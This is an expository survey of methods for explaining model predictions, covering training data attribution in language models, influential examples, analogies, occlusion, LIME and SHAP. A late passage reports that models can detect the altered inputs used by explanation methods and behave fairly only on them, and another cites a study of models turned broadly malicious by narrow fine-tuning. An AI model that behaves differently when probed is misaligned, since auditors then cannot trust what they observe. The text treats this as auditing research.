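When researchers teach a model invented facts, they know which documents it learned them from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model made-up functions that always return the same value, then tested whether different methods could find the responsible documents. With one document per function, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the documents. With 50 per function, it found less than 10%. For the same change, EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, dropped from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents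 worded like the test question reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive names.

Yu and colleagues found that the evidence in a document usually lies in a few tokens, and that averaging over the whole text obscures it. The usual loss makes this worse because its gradient for each token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the factor shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of its size. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one test, the share rose from 1% to 100%.

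Whether keyword search outperforms other methods depends on how much wording the question and the evidence share. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. In tests with a Llama model of about a billion parameters, keyword search recovered 24% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 58% for a method that compares gradients. Comparing the model's internal states recovered 55%, so most of the improvement over keyword search didn't require estimating influence.

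Jiao and colleagues also used attribution to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless ones. When the harmless data included refusals of harmful requests, which look much like unsafe examples, EK-FAC's score on the same model fell from 0.61 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect. The score of a classifier designed to detect unsafe text barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. No method was best across all their tasks.

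*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven language models and five tasks. The methods ranked training examples using gradients, the model's internal states, a separate text-similarity model or shared words. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on text similarity, which suggests that these methods measure different things.

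They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Even this may overstate the agreement. The test fits a separate weight for each output, and the weight can be negative, so two methods that rank documents in opposite orders would appear to agree. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone who wants to claim certain data mattered could pick whichever method supports the claim.

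### Influential examples that look unrelated

Someone who asks why the three-point model predicts 3.29 for x = 2 can learn something from the case (3, 6) that they would not learn from the nearest neighbor. A developer can check whether the 6 is a typing error and, if so, correct it and retrain the model. Finding such errors is probably the best use of influential examples. Choosing new training data is a different task, because the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out.

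Influential training examples are much less useful to the person affected by a prediction. Suppose a bank trained its loan model on past borrowers and told a refused applicant that one borrower's default had lowered the applicant's score. The applicant would learn something about where the rule came from, but not what the rule is or what income would have been enough. If the borrower's finances were nothing like the applicant's, the applicant might reasonably conclude that the model was unfair or broken, even though the default may only have helped set how much weight the model gives to debt for every applicant.

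Ranking training cases by influence also produces a top ten even when no single case mattered. When a model is trained on millions of cases, removing any one will rarely change a decision, so the highest-ranked case may not be influential by the definition above. This is harder to notice with methods that scale all gradients to the same length, as in Sindlinger and colleagues' evaluation, because their scores no longer estimate the size of the effect. Users should at least see how much the prediction would change if a case were removed, ideally confirmed by retraining.

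A training example that influenced a language model's answer may not be evidence for that answer, though the two are easy to confuse. A fragment like "Buenos Aires, October 23." may well have helped a model name the capital of Argentina, but it gives the user no reason to believe the answer. Someone who wants to check a claim would do better to search for a text that states it.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) try to make influential examples easier to interpret. They start from a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to a concept, such as "evil", and estimate which training texts strengthened that pattern. They argue that starting from a single output instead favors texts that merely share its wording.

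The method was tested on models that come to behave maliciously in general after further training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. Repeating that training without the texts the method ranked highest reduced the malicious behavior more than leaving out those chosen by ordinary influence functions. A much simpler method, which only measures how strongly each text activates the pattern, often did about as well as influence functions and was 20 times faster.

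The concept works much like a caption that tells the reader what a sample is an example of. Insecure code shown next to a malicious answer about something else would probably puzzle a user, but the label "evil" suggests what connects them. However, somebody has to choose the concept before the search begins, so the label can't reveal a connection nobody had thought of.

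## Analogies

An analogy compares relations, so its two sides don't have to be as similar as a nearest neighbor and the case it is meant to explain. Darwin could compare a pigeon breeder to a hard winter, though they have little else in common, because both affect which animals leave offspring.

Researchers have used several kinds of analogy to explain predictions. Some search the data for two cases that differ in the same way as the case being explained differs from a third. Others argue from precedent, as lawyers do. Others compare an unfamiliar concept with a familiar one, such as by saying that a pattern of glands indicates cancer as clearly as a horn indicates a unicorn.

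### Four cases in proportion

An analogical proportion is the relation "a is to b as c is to d" between four cases. Hüllermeier proposes using analogical proportions to explain predictions. If four cases are in proportion, we assume that the model's outputs for them are too, so three known outputs suggest the fourth.

For a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0), there are 16 ways to assign values to four cases. Six of them count as proportions:

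| a | b | c | d | Change within each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 in both |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 0 in both |

The pattern 0, 1, 1, 0 is not a proportion, because the feature appears in one pair and disappears in the other.

Numerical features can be in proportion to some degree. After scaling each feature to run from 0 to 1, one can calculate

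v(a, b, c, d) = 1 − |(a − b) − (c − d)|

if a − b and c − d have the same sign, and set v to 0 otherwise. For the values 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the differences are 0.3 and 0.2, so v is 0.9. The degree for whole cases is the average over their features.

Hüllermeier tried this on 172 mathematics journals, each with five measurements, such as its yearly citations, and a quality category of A*, A, B or C. The editors of one C journal might ask why it wasn't in B. Hüllermeier found an A journal and two B journals such that the A journal was to the first B journal as the second B journal was to the C journal, to a degree of about 0.98. The A journal was not especially similar to the second B journal. The editors learn that the difference between the second B journal and theirs is about the same size as the difference between two other journals that are one category apart. This explanation assumes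 that the step from A to B is comparable to the step from B to C, which the categories don't guarantee.

An analogy can also show that a difference is too small to matter. If the manager of a B-rated journal thinks it deserves an A because it is slightly better than another B journal, Hüllermeier suggests pointing to two other B journals that differ by the same amount.

Each of these journals has 171 possible neighbors, but there are about 4.9 million possible ordered triples of other journals with which it could form a proportion. Hüllermeier counts this as an advantage, since a good analogy may exist where no close neighbor does. But with so many candidates, it would probably also be easy to find a good-looking analogy for a wrong prediction. Hüllermeier leaves open how to choose among the candidates and calls the evidence for the approach anecdotal.

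### When an exact proportion misleads

The loan model approves a score of at least 20, where the score is income − 2 × debt, plus 3 × years employed if debt is below 10. Four applicants are in exact proportion:

| | Income | Debt | Years employed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40 | 8 | 2 | 30 | approved |
| b | 40 | 12 | 2 | 16 | refused |
| c | 30 | 8 | 2 | 20 | approved |
| d, our applicant | 30 | 12 | 2 | 6 | refused |

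Debt rises by 4 in both pairs and nothing else changes. If 1 means approval and 0 means refusal, the first three decisions are 1, 0 and 1, so the fourth must be 0 to complete the proportion. The analogy correctly predicts a refusal and points to the debt as the reason.

Now suppose the first two applicants had an income of 60. Their scores would be 50 and 36, so the bank would approve both. The four cases would still be in exact proportion, but the first three decisions would all be 1, so by analogy we would predict that the bank approves our applicant.

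The extra debt lowers the score by 14 in both pairs, 8 for the debt itself and 6 because employment stops counting. The analogy therefore holds for the score but not for the decision, because the drop from 20 to 6 crosses the threshold and the drop from 50 to 36 doesn't.

An analogy can also be wrong about the score. With an income of 30 and a debt of 8, a second year of employment raises the score from 17 to 20 and turns a refusal into an approval. With the same income and a debt of 12, the score is 6 with or without the second year. These four cases are also in exact proportion, and the analogy again predicts that the bank approves our applicant. Unlike Khalifa's analogy between numbers and letters, which was sound but taught nobody anything, these two analogies would leave the applicant with a false belief.

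The transfer depends on the assumption that the change has the same effect in the second pair as in the first. This always holds when the score is a weighted sum of the features, because equal differences in the inputs then produce equal differences in the score. It can fail when the model has thresholds or interactions between features, and an opaque model may have many of both.

*Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) lists four criteria for good analogical arguments, which the philosopher Paul Bartha attributes to Aristotle. One is the number of similarities, on which the misleading loan analogies do as well as any analogy could. Another is that good analogies derive from common causes or general laws. In the example with incomes of 60, the law would have to be that raising a debt from 8 to 12 leaves an approved applicant approved, which is false.

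Aristotle's criteria also let people use a good analogy without knowing the law behind it. This suits the applicant, who can't see the formula. But someone still has to check that the law holds, for example by looking at many analogies instead of one. In the learning method that Hüllermeier starts from, the strongest analogies vote on the prediction. Telling the user how the vote split would be more informative than showing one analogy that happens to agree with the model.

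### Models that judge pairs

Some models take two inputs and say how similar they are. Doctors might use one to find earlier patients who resemble a new one. Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, explain such a judgment by finding other pairs that stand in the same relation. Their method looks for pairs that do well on three counts:

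- The model gives the pair nearly the same distance as the pair in question.
- The two members differ in the same direction. To measure this, the method represents each member as a list of numbers, subtracts one list from the other, and compares the result with that for the original pair.
- The pairs differ from one another. If a model calls two patients similar and the analogous pairs share a disease but vary in wealth, the disease is more likely to be the reason.

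In one example, two sentences said that chaos had let foreign companies log and fish without controls, and one of them also mentioned a "dolphin scheme". The model put them at a distance of 0.19, where 0 means identical. As an analogy, the method found two sentences about Singapore's trade with the United States, one of which added that Singapore is a small city-state. The model put this pair at a distance of 0.21. The comparison suggests that the model treats a little extra context as a minor difference.

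Other analogies were less convincing. The sentences "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard" had a distance of 0.38, and their top three analogies included a pair about women running (0.19) and a pair about the rules of cricket (0.59).

The researchers asked 41 people, mostly from data science, engineering and business analytics, to predict whether the model would call two sentences similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. Participants saw ten pairs of sentences, each with explanations from three of five methods. They predicted the model's answers significantly better with these analogies than with examples chosen by two simpler methods. They did about as well with a method that lists the important words and accounts for how those words interact.

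However, participants also saw the model's distance for each analogous pair, and the method had chosen those pairs partly because their distances matched the answer. A participant could therefore do well by copying the distances without thinking about the sentences. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues say they have evidence that participants used their own judgment. Even so, one of the simpler methods chose pairs by direction alone, so some of the method's advantage over it may come from the matching distances.

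### Arguing from precedent

Lawyers argue that a court should decide a new case as it decided an old one, and their opponents reply that the two cases differ. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, turn this exchange into a post hoc method. It needs the training cases, the model's output and, for each feature, the outcome that a higher or lower value favors. It then constructs a debate:

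1. The side defending the model's decision cites a past case with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible. A difference is relevant only if it makes the new case weaker for that outcome.
2. The other side points out the relevant differences, or cites a past case with the opposite outcome.
3. The defending side replies that other features compensate for the differences.

If there are no relevant differences, the precedent is said to force the decision. The bank refused Omar, who had the same income and debt as our applicant but had worked longer. His refusal forces the refusal of anyone with the same income and debt who has worked for less time. This reasoning requires only that more income, less debt and longer employment never count against an applicant, which is true of the loan model. The threshold and the interaction that spoiled the proportions therefore don't affect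 it.

Suppose the bank had lost Omar's file and had to cite Ruth instead. It refused her with an income of 60, a debt of 27 and one year of employment. The other side could object that our applicant owes less than half as much and has worked a year longer. The defending side could answer that the applicant's income is only half of Ruth's. The lower income does offset the other differences, since both applicants score 6, but the method cannot establish that. It shows users what they would have to accept for the refusal to be justified.

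Prakken and Ratsma say their method justifies a decision and does not describe how the model reached it. A model could refuse our applicant for an absurd reason, and Omar's case would still support the refusal. They think the method also gives users grounds to criticize a decision, because a user may reject the assumptions it depends on.

Tests of the method used data about mushrooms, customers of a telecom company and applicants to a master's program. With the full data sets, over 90% of cases had a precedent with no relevant differences, so the later steps of the debate were rarely needed. But precedents often conflicted. For more than half of the telecom customers, the data also contained a precedent that forced the opposite outcome.

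Prakken and Ratsma then used the method to defend the predictions of separately trained models. Among the telecom customers, it found a precedent with no relevant differences for 96.88% of correct predictions and 93.51% of wrong ones, so a user who saw one would learn almost nothing about whether the prediction was right. The gap was much wider for the master's applicants, with 95.09% for correct predictions and 68.75% for wrong ones.

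The method also can't handle a feature such as blood pressure, where both high and low values suggest disease. Prakken and Ratsma did not test it with users, and say that such tests are needed.

### Everyday analogies and who finds them helpful

An everyday analogy explains something unfamiliar by comparing it with something the user already knows. *It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2022) uses such analogies to help people without medical or technical training understand explanations that cite expert concepts. For example, a program might diagnose prostate cancer because it detected "cribriform and fused glands", which means nothing to most patients. The paper compares this to recognizing a unicorn by its horn.

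The patient learns that the evidence is strong, but not what the glands are or why they indicate cancer. He and colleagues think this can be enough to make a decision. They point out that airline passengers don't need to understand lift and drag to decide whether to fly.

One study collected analogies from 100 people recruited online, who wrote six each. Half of them explained why a food counted as high or low in calories, and half why a picture showed a certain kind of room. They filled in templates for different strengths of evidence, such as "is definitely a sign of" and "can seldom be found in". Five experts with at least a basic knowledge of machine learning then rated 294 of the 600 analogies.

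The 2024 paper by He and colleagues reports 358 ratings of analogies that followed the instructions. In 31% of these ratings, the expert judged the analogy to be false, even if its two terms were swapped. The others received these average scores out of 5:

| Quality | Average score |
|---|---|
| Familiarity of the everyday concepts | 4.19 |
| Simplicity | 4.11 |
| Usefulness in other contexts | 3.52 |
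| Helpfulness | 3.23 |
| Similarity of the two relations | 3.01 |
| Match between the things compared | 2.66 |

The writers were good at finding simple, familiar comparisons but less good at making the relations match, which is what makes a comparison an analogy. All the other qualities correlated with helpfulness, most strongly simplicity (0.467) and least strongly the match between the things compared (0.191). This is weak evidence that these qualities make an analogy helpful, because the same expert gave all the scores for an analogy and may have given the ones they liked higher scores on every quality.

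The experts also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement on helpfulness was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One analogy compared the fact that lemon is seldom found in high-calorie food to the fact that having hair is irrelevant for recognizing a human. Two experts rated its helpfulness 5 and two rated it 1.

### Analogies in a skin cancer task

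He and his colleagues next tested whether the best of these analogies help people use a program's advice. They asked 280 people, most of them with no experience of skin cancer, to judge whether 14 skin lesions were malignant. Participants gave an answer before seeing the program's advice and could change it afterward. The program was right about ten of the lesions.

One of the five groups saw only the advice. A second also saw which medical concepts the program had relied on and how strongly. A third saw this written in sentences, for instance that a certain kind of streak "is definitely a sign of malignant". A fourth saw the same sentences with analogies, such as that a beak is a definite sign of a bird. The fifth could click to see the analogies.

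| Shown with the advice | Final accuracy | Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 53% | 32% |
| Concepts | 64% | 49% | 48% |
| Sentences | 65% | 70% | 35% |
| Sentences and analogies | 62% | 54% | 39% |
| Sentences, analogies on request | 63% | 58% | 43% |

Appropriate reliance means doing well in both of the last two columns. The sentences alone made people significantly more willing to accept correct advice, but adding analogies removed this benefit. The differences in the other two columns were not statistically significant. People who saw analogies were also no better afterwards at identifying which concepts indicated cancer.

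He and colleagues suggest that participants distrusted the program when its analogies seemed implausible, and that many relied on intuition anyway. Participants most often complained that they couldn't connect the analogy with the medical concept. Of those who always saw analogies, 24.5% found them helpful, compared with 51.6% of those who could ask for them. The researchers therefore recommend offering analogies on request and adapting them to the user. However, the group that could ask for analogies did not rely on the program significantly better.

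A simpler explanation is that the analogies added no information. The phrase "definitely a sign" already conveys how strong the evidence is, and the analogy to a bird's beak only repeats it. One participant compared the analogies to saying that "water is wet". He et al. acknowledge that they used analogies only to convey how relevant a concept was, and that analogies can express more complex relations, so the study doesn't show that a richer analogy would fail. They also warn that if the concept-based explanation misdescribes the model, the analogy will too, and its familiarity may make the mistake more persuasive.

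### Analogies for a program's accuracy

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tried using analogies to explain something simpler, the statement that a program is 75% accurate. They had some reason for optimism because earlier research had found that familiar analogies help people understand medical risks.

In the main study, 281 people decided on ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a program that was right about seven of them. One group saw only the advice, and another also saw the program's reliability given as 75%. A third group saw this figure with an analogy, which compared the program's reliability to the accuracy of five-day weather forecasts, the effectiveness of the AstraZeneca covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

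Final accuracy was 54% with the advice alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with the analogy. The analogy group did significantly worse, but no measure of how people relied on the program differed significantly between groups. Of the 57 participants who commented negatively on the analogies, 14 said the percentage was clear enough by itself and another 14 said they didn't know the thing it was compared to.

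He and colleagues think people overestimated their own ability to judge loans. In a pilot study, participants without advice were right only 43% of the time. The researchers suggest that the analogies then made people more aware that the program could be wrong, so relying on it seemed riskier than trusting themselves. One participant did remark that even weather experts can't be sure. But the study did not measure overconfidence, and if people had become warier of the program, they should have agreed with it less often. The drop in accuracy is still largely unexplained.

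The second study tested whether the choice of analogy caused the problem. Each of 248 people used all three analogies, each for four applications. They were far more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains (5.08 compared with 1.70 out of 6), but relied on the program similarly with both, so unfamiliarity probably wasn't the problem. Because everyone saw analogies, the study can't show whether people would have done better without them.

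### Analogies written by language models

Both the online writers and the researchers found it hard to produce many good analogies, and language models are an obvious alternative. *Teaching Through Analogies* (2026) has 12 language models write analogies for teaching. In some versions of the task, the model gets only the names of the two things to compare. In others, it also gets background or a list of which parts correspond. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores the results. Seven graduate students also rated 45 pairings, three for each of 15 concepts, and ranked them by how useful they would be for learning. *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025) examines how well such analogies work for students and in classrooms.

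An analogy for a model's prediction is harder to check than one for a scientific concept, which a teacher can check once and reuse for years. The model's reasons may be unknown, and a language model could write an equally fluent analogy for the wrong reason. Asking users how useful they find the analogy is unlikely to reveal the error. In the skin cancer study, people's ratings of how helpful they found the analogies correlated with their trust in the program, but not with how they used its advice.

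## Changing the input to see what the prediction depends on

Causal manipulation means changing the case and running the model again to see what the prediction depends on, whereas similar cases and analogies leave the case unchanged. Models are unusually easy to experiment on, since anyone with access can rerun one as often as they like with a single value changed.

Changing an input can show that a feature affects the model's output, but not whether it affects anything in the world. For example, employment doesn't affect the loan model's prediction when an applicant's debt is 10 or more, and anyone can confirm this by entering different figures. People with large debts may still be more likely to repay if they have kept the same job for years, but only evidence about borrowers could show whether they are.

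### Covering parts of an image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier recognizes an object itself or relies on its surroundings. They moved a gray square across a photograph, covering one part at a time, and recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct label at each position. This technique, called occlusion, maps the regions that affect the prediction.

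In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's later layers responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. Someone who looked only at that feature would have wrongly concluded that the classification depended most on the text.

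A gray square removes information from the picture but also becomes part of the network's input. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how Zhou and colleagues later used a patch of random pixels instead. Every method of this kind requires choosing what to put in place of the original.

Covering one region at a time can also miss regions that provide the same evidence. If a photograph contained two Pomeranians, covering either one might not change the prediction, and the map would wrongly show both dogs as unimportant.

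### Varying one feature at a time

For a table of numbers, the simplest experiment is to vary one feature and hold the others fixed. *midr* (2025) gives the standard definition of the resulting curve, which plots the prediction for one case against that feature's value.

For the refused applicant (income 30, debt 12, 2 years in employment), the income curve rises by 1 point per unit and reaches the approval threshold of 20 at an income of 44. The employment curve is flat. As debt falls from 12 to 8 one unit at a time, the score goes 6, 8, 10, 18, 20. The score jumps by 8 points when debt falls from 10 to 9 because employment starts to count.

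An older method, the partial dependence plot, averages such curves over many cases. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, showed what the average can hide. Leaving out random noise, their example was

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ (the last term only if X₃ ≥ 0)

In one example, Y falls by 5 for each unit increase in X₂ when X₃ is negative and rises by 5 otherwise. X₃ is negative half the time, so the two effects cancel out. The curve of the average prediction against X₂ is therefore flat, and X₂ seems not to matter. To avoid this problem, Goldstein and colleagues drew a separate curve for each case. In data on Boston neighborhoods, the average curve suggested that the age of the homes had little effect on their predicted value. The separate curves showed that predicted value tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few.

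The loan model would have a similar problem. If half of all applicants had debts below 10, the average curve for employment would rise by 1.5 points a year, which is wrong for every applicant.

### Fitting a simple model nearby

The flat curve for employment doesn't tell the applicant that employment would matter if the debt were smaller. To detect such combinations, somebody has to change several features at once, and then the results need summarizing. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, did this with LIME, which fits a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the opaque one near a single input. It works as follows:

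1. Describe the case in terms a person can follow, such as the words in a message or the patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing some of these at random. A removed word disappears, and a removed patch turns gray.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the model's outputs, so that errors on nearby copies count most.

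In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model and each z is an altered copy of the input. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original input, and σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of the surrogate g, in practice by limiting how many features it may use.

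In one test, a classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that for one message it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier would probably have failed on messages from other sources, and its accuracy score did not show this.

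One can shift numerical features slightly instead of removing them, as Nugent and Cunningham did to decide how much each feature should count when looking for neighbors. If every altered copy of the refused applicant keeps a debt above 10, the surrogate fits perfectly, with weights of 1 for income, −2 for debt and 0 for employment.

A wider region gives a different answer. Suppose the copies keep the same income but combine debts of 8, 12 and 16 with 1, 2 and 3 years of employment, all equally weighted. The best-fitting weights are now −2.75 for debt and 1 for employment. An extra year adds 3 points when debt is below 10 and nothing when it is above 10, so a weight of 1 is wrong for every applicant. The surrogate also gives the applicant a score of 8 instead of 6.

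Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear surrogate may be faithful if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the copies and telling the user. This would help here, because the poor fit would warn the user about the wider region, but it wouldn't help if the features were unsuitable. In their example, a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and no list of patches could show that the color was responsible.

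### Dividing the difference between features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and some reference output among the features. It is based on Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose the reference is an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 8 and 4 years in employment, whose score is 40 − 16 + 12 = 36. The refused applicant scores 30 points less. To divide these 30 points, start with the reference applicant and replace the figures one at a time with the refused applicant's. The effect of each replacement can depend on the order, so the method averages over all six orders:

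| Order | Income | Debt | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt before employment (three orders) | −10 | −20 | 0 |
| Employment before debt (three orders) | −10 | −14 | −6 |
| Average | −10 | −17 | −3 |

If the debt changes first, it removes 8 points directly and 12 more because four years of employment stop counting. If employment changes first, having two fewer years removes 6 points, and the debt then removes 14.

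The general formula for feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S of the other features. v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the values of the case being explained, and the fraction is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly those features come before i. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only division that satisfies three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction when combined with the reference output, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

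Most models can't run with a feature missing, so features treated as absent need replacement values. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the known features. This is hard to compute, so a common shortcut is to draw the other features from the data as if they were independent of the known ones. A cruder shortcut is to replace the other features with their averages. The simplest choice is to use the values of one reference applicant, as above.

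Lundberg and Lee found weights for the altered copies that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. These weights are largest for copies with nearly all or nearly none of the original features, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original.

### Why employment gets both 0 and −3

The surrogate gives employment a weight of 0 because a slightly longer or shorter time in employment would not change the applicant's score. The Shapley value of −3 is employment's share of the 30-point difference between the applicant and the reference applicant. It isn't 0 because employment affects the score when debt is as low as the reference applicant's 8, and half of the orders change employment before debt.

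Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The −3 does not mean that an applicant would recover 3 points after two more years in the job.

The contributions also depend heavily on the reference. When the applicant is compared with Omar, who also scores 6 and differs only in employment, all three features get 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that most methods for dividing a prediction among features give results relative to a chosen reference distribution, so a contribution means little unless its reference is also reported.

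The contributions also depend on whether the explanation is of the score or the decision. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and the original reference applicant is kept, debt gets −1 and the other two features get 0, because every combination with a debt of 8 is approved and every combination with a debt of 12 is refused. Yet an income of 44 would have led to approval, so a contribution of 0 doesn't mean that changing the feature would make no difference.

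### Unrealistic inputs and correlated features

Mixing two people's figures can produce an applicant who could not exist. If the bank also recorded income tax, a mixed applicant might earn 30 and pay the tax due on 90. The model will still return a score, but its training gives no reason to expect that score to be sensible. Goldstein and colleagues partly address this by marking each case's actual value on its curve, so viewers can see how far the curve extends beyond it.

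The full definition of SHAP avoids most impossible mixtures by averaging only over cases that share the known features. But this can give credit to features the model never uses. Suppose the model ignores tax, tax is always the same fraction of income, and the average income is 40. Anyone who knows the tax then knows the income, so whichever of the two is considered first gets the full −10. Averaging over the possible orders gives each −5, although changing the tax figure alone would never change a score.

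*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) tries to handle such cases with a diagram of which features influence which others, so that a feature gets credit for both its direct and indirect effects. This is sensible when somebody knows the diagram, which is obvious for income and tax but probably not for most of the columns in a bank's records.

Correlated features also make rankings unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. If developers retrain it with different random numbers, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the ratio first the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

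They also gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete all at once. This is because two equally good models may rely on two correlated features to different degrees, so a ranking that is faithful to one model is unfaithful to the other. They propose averaging the results over at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable.

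The average is a good summary of what the data support, but it is less useful to a refused applicant because it also describes 24 models that the bank didn't use. The instability still matters to that applicant, because the lender's stated main reason for the refusal may have depended on a random number, even if that reason correctly describes the model.

### Unstable results and disagreement

LIME picks the altered copies at random, so it can give different answers for the same model. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made it fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified several sources of uncertainty in its results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME in a comparison on artificial data. Using more copies reduces the random variation, but the user still has to choose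 how wide the region should be, and that choice changed employment's weight from 0 to 1 in the loan example.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose that different methods should give consistent explanations in comparable contexts. They add that each method must first give consistent results by itself, since several methods can agree and all be wrong. This is a reasonable test, but disagreement is a warning sign only when two methods are supposed to measure the same thing. LIME and SHAP disagree about employment without either being mistaken, and forcing them to agree would lose information.

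Some models are built to deceive these tests. Altered copies often look different from real data, so a developer can build a model that detects them and behaves well only on them. A bank's program could apply a forbidden rule to real applications and a fair one to everything else. Slack and colleagues showed that biased classifiers could fool both LIME and SHAP on data from COMPAS, and *SHLIME* (2025) builds on that work to look for defenses. Auditors who suspect deception should use only changes that produce realistic cases, which are harder for a program to detect.

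### What the contributions can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more basic limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference from the reference output, and linear if a feature that doesn't interact with others gets the same contribution as it would by itself. For reasonably flexible models, such as neural networks, a user who has only these contributions can't be sure of doing better than random guessing when predicting how the output would respond to a change in a feature.

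This is because the contributions depend partly on how the model behaves far from the case being explained. Suppose the bank made each year of employment worth 9 points instead of 3 for people with debts below 10. Nothing would change for the refused applicant or for anyone with similar figures, but employment's Shapley value would go from −3 to −9, and debt's from −17 to −35. Conversely, a developer could change how a model behaves near a case and adjust it elsewhere to keep the contributions the same.

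The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and tried to tell from the contributions whether raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP performed close to random guessing. LIME and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did better than guessing on images.

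The experiment on raising a feature partly tests a misreading, that a high contribution means raising the feature will help. This can be false even for a simple formula. An applicant with a debt of 5 gets +6 for debt against a reference debt of 8 because the debt is low, and raising it would lower the score. But the misreading is common, and the theorem covers every other way of using the contributions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out.

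Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show how badly SHAP can mislead with a model that has just two features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, feature 1 guarantees an output of 1 and feature 2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75. Fixing feature 1 first raises it by 0.25 to 1, and fixing feature 2 then changes nothing. Fixing feature 2 first raises it by 0.5 to 1.25, and fixing feature 1 then lowers it by 0.25 to 1. Averaged over the two orders, feature 1 gets 0 and feature 2 gets 0.25.

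To correct the scores, Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but apply it to whether a group of features guarantees the prediction, instead of to the model's average output. In a simple version, a group counts as 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, so feature 1 gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. This matches what most people would mean by "the feature that mattered". The original scores still accurately divide up the prediction's difference from the average, but hardly anyone looking at this model would want to know that.

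### Whether tinkering is counterfactual reasoning

Páez worries that people who change inputs are generalizing from too little. He also denies that changing inputs is "genuine counterfactual reasoning", which he thinks is purely theoretical and relies on knowledge of how the model works.

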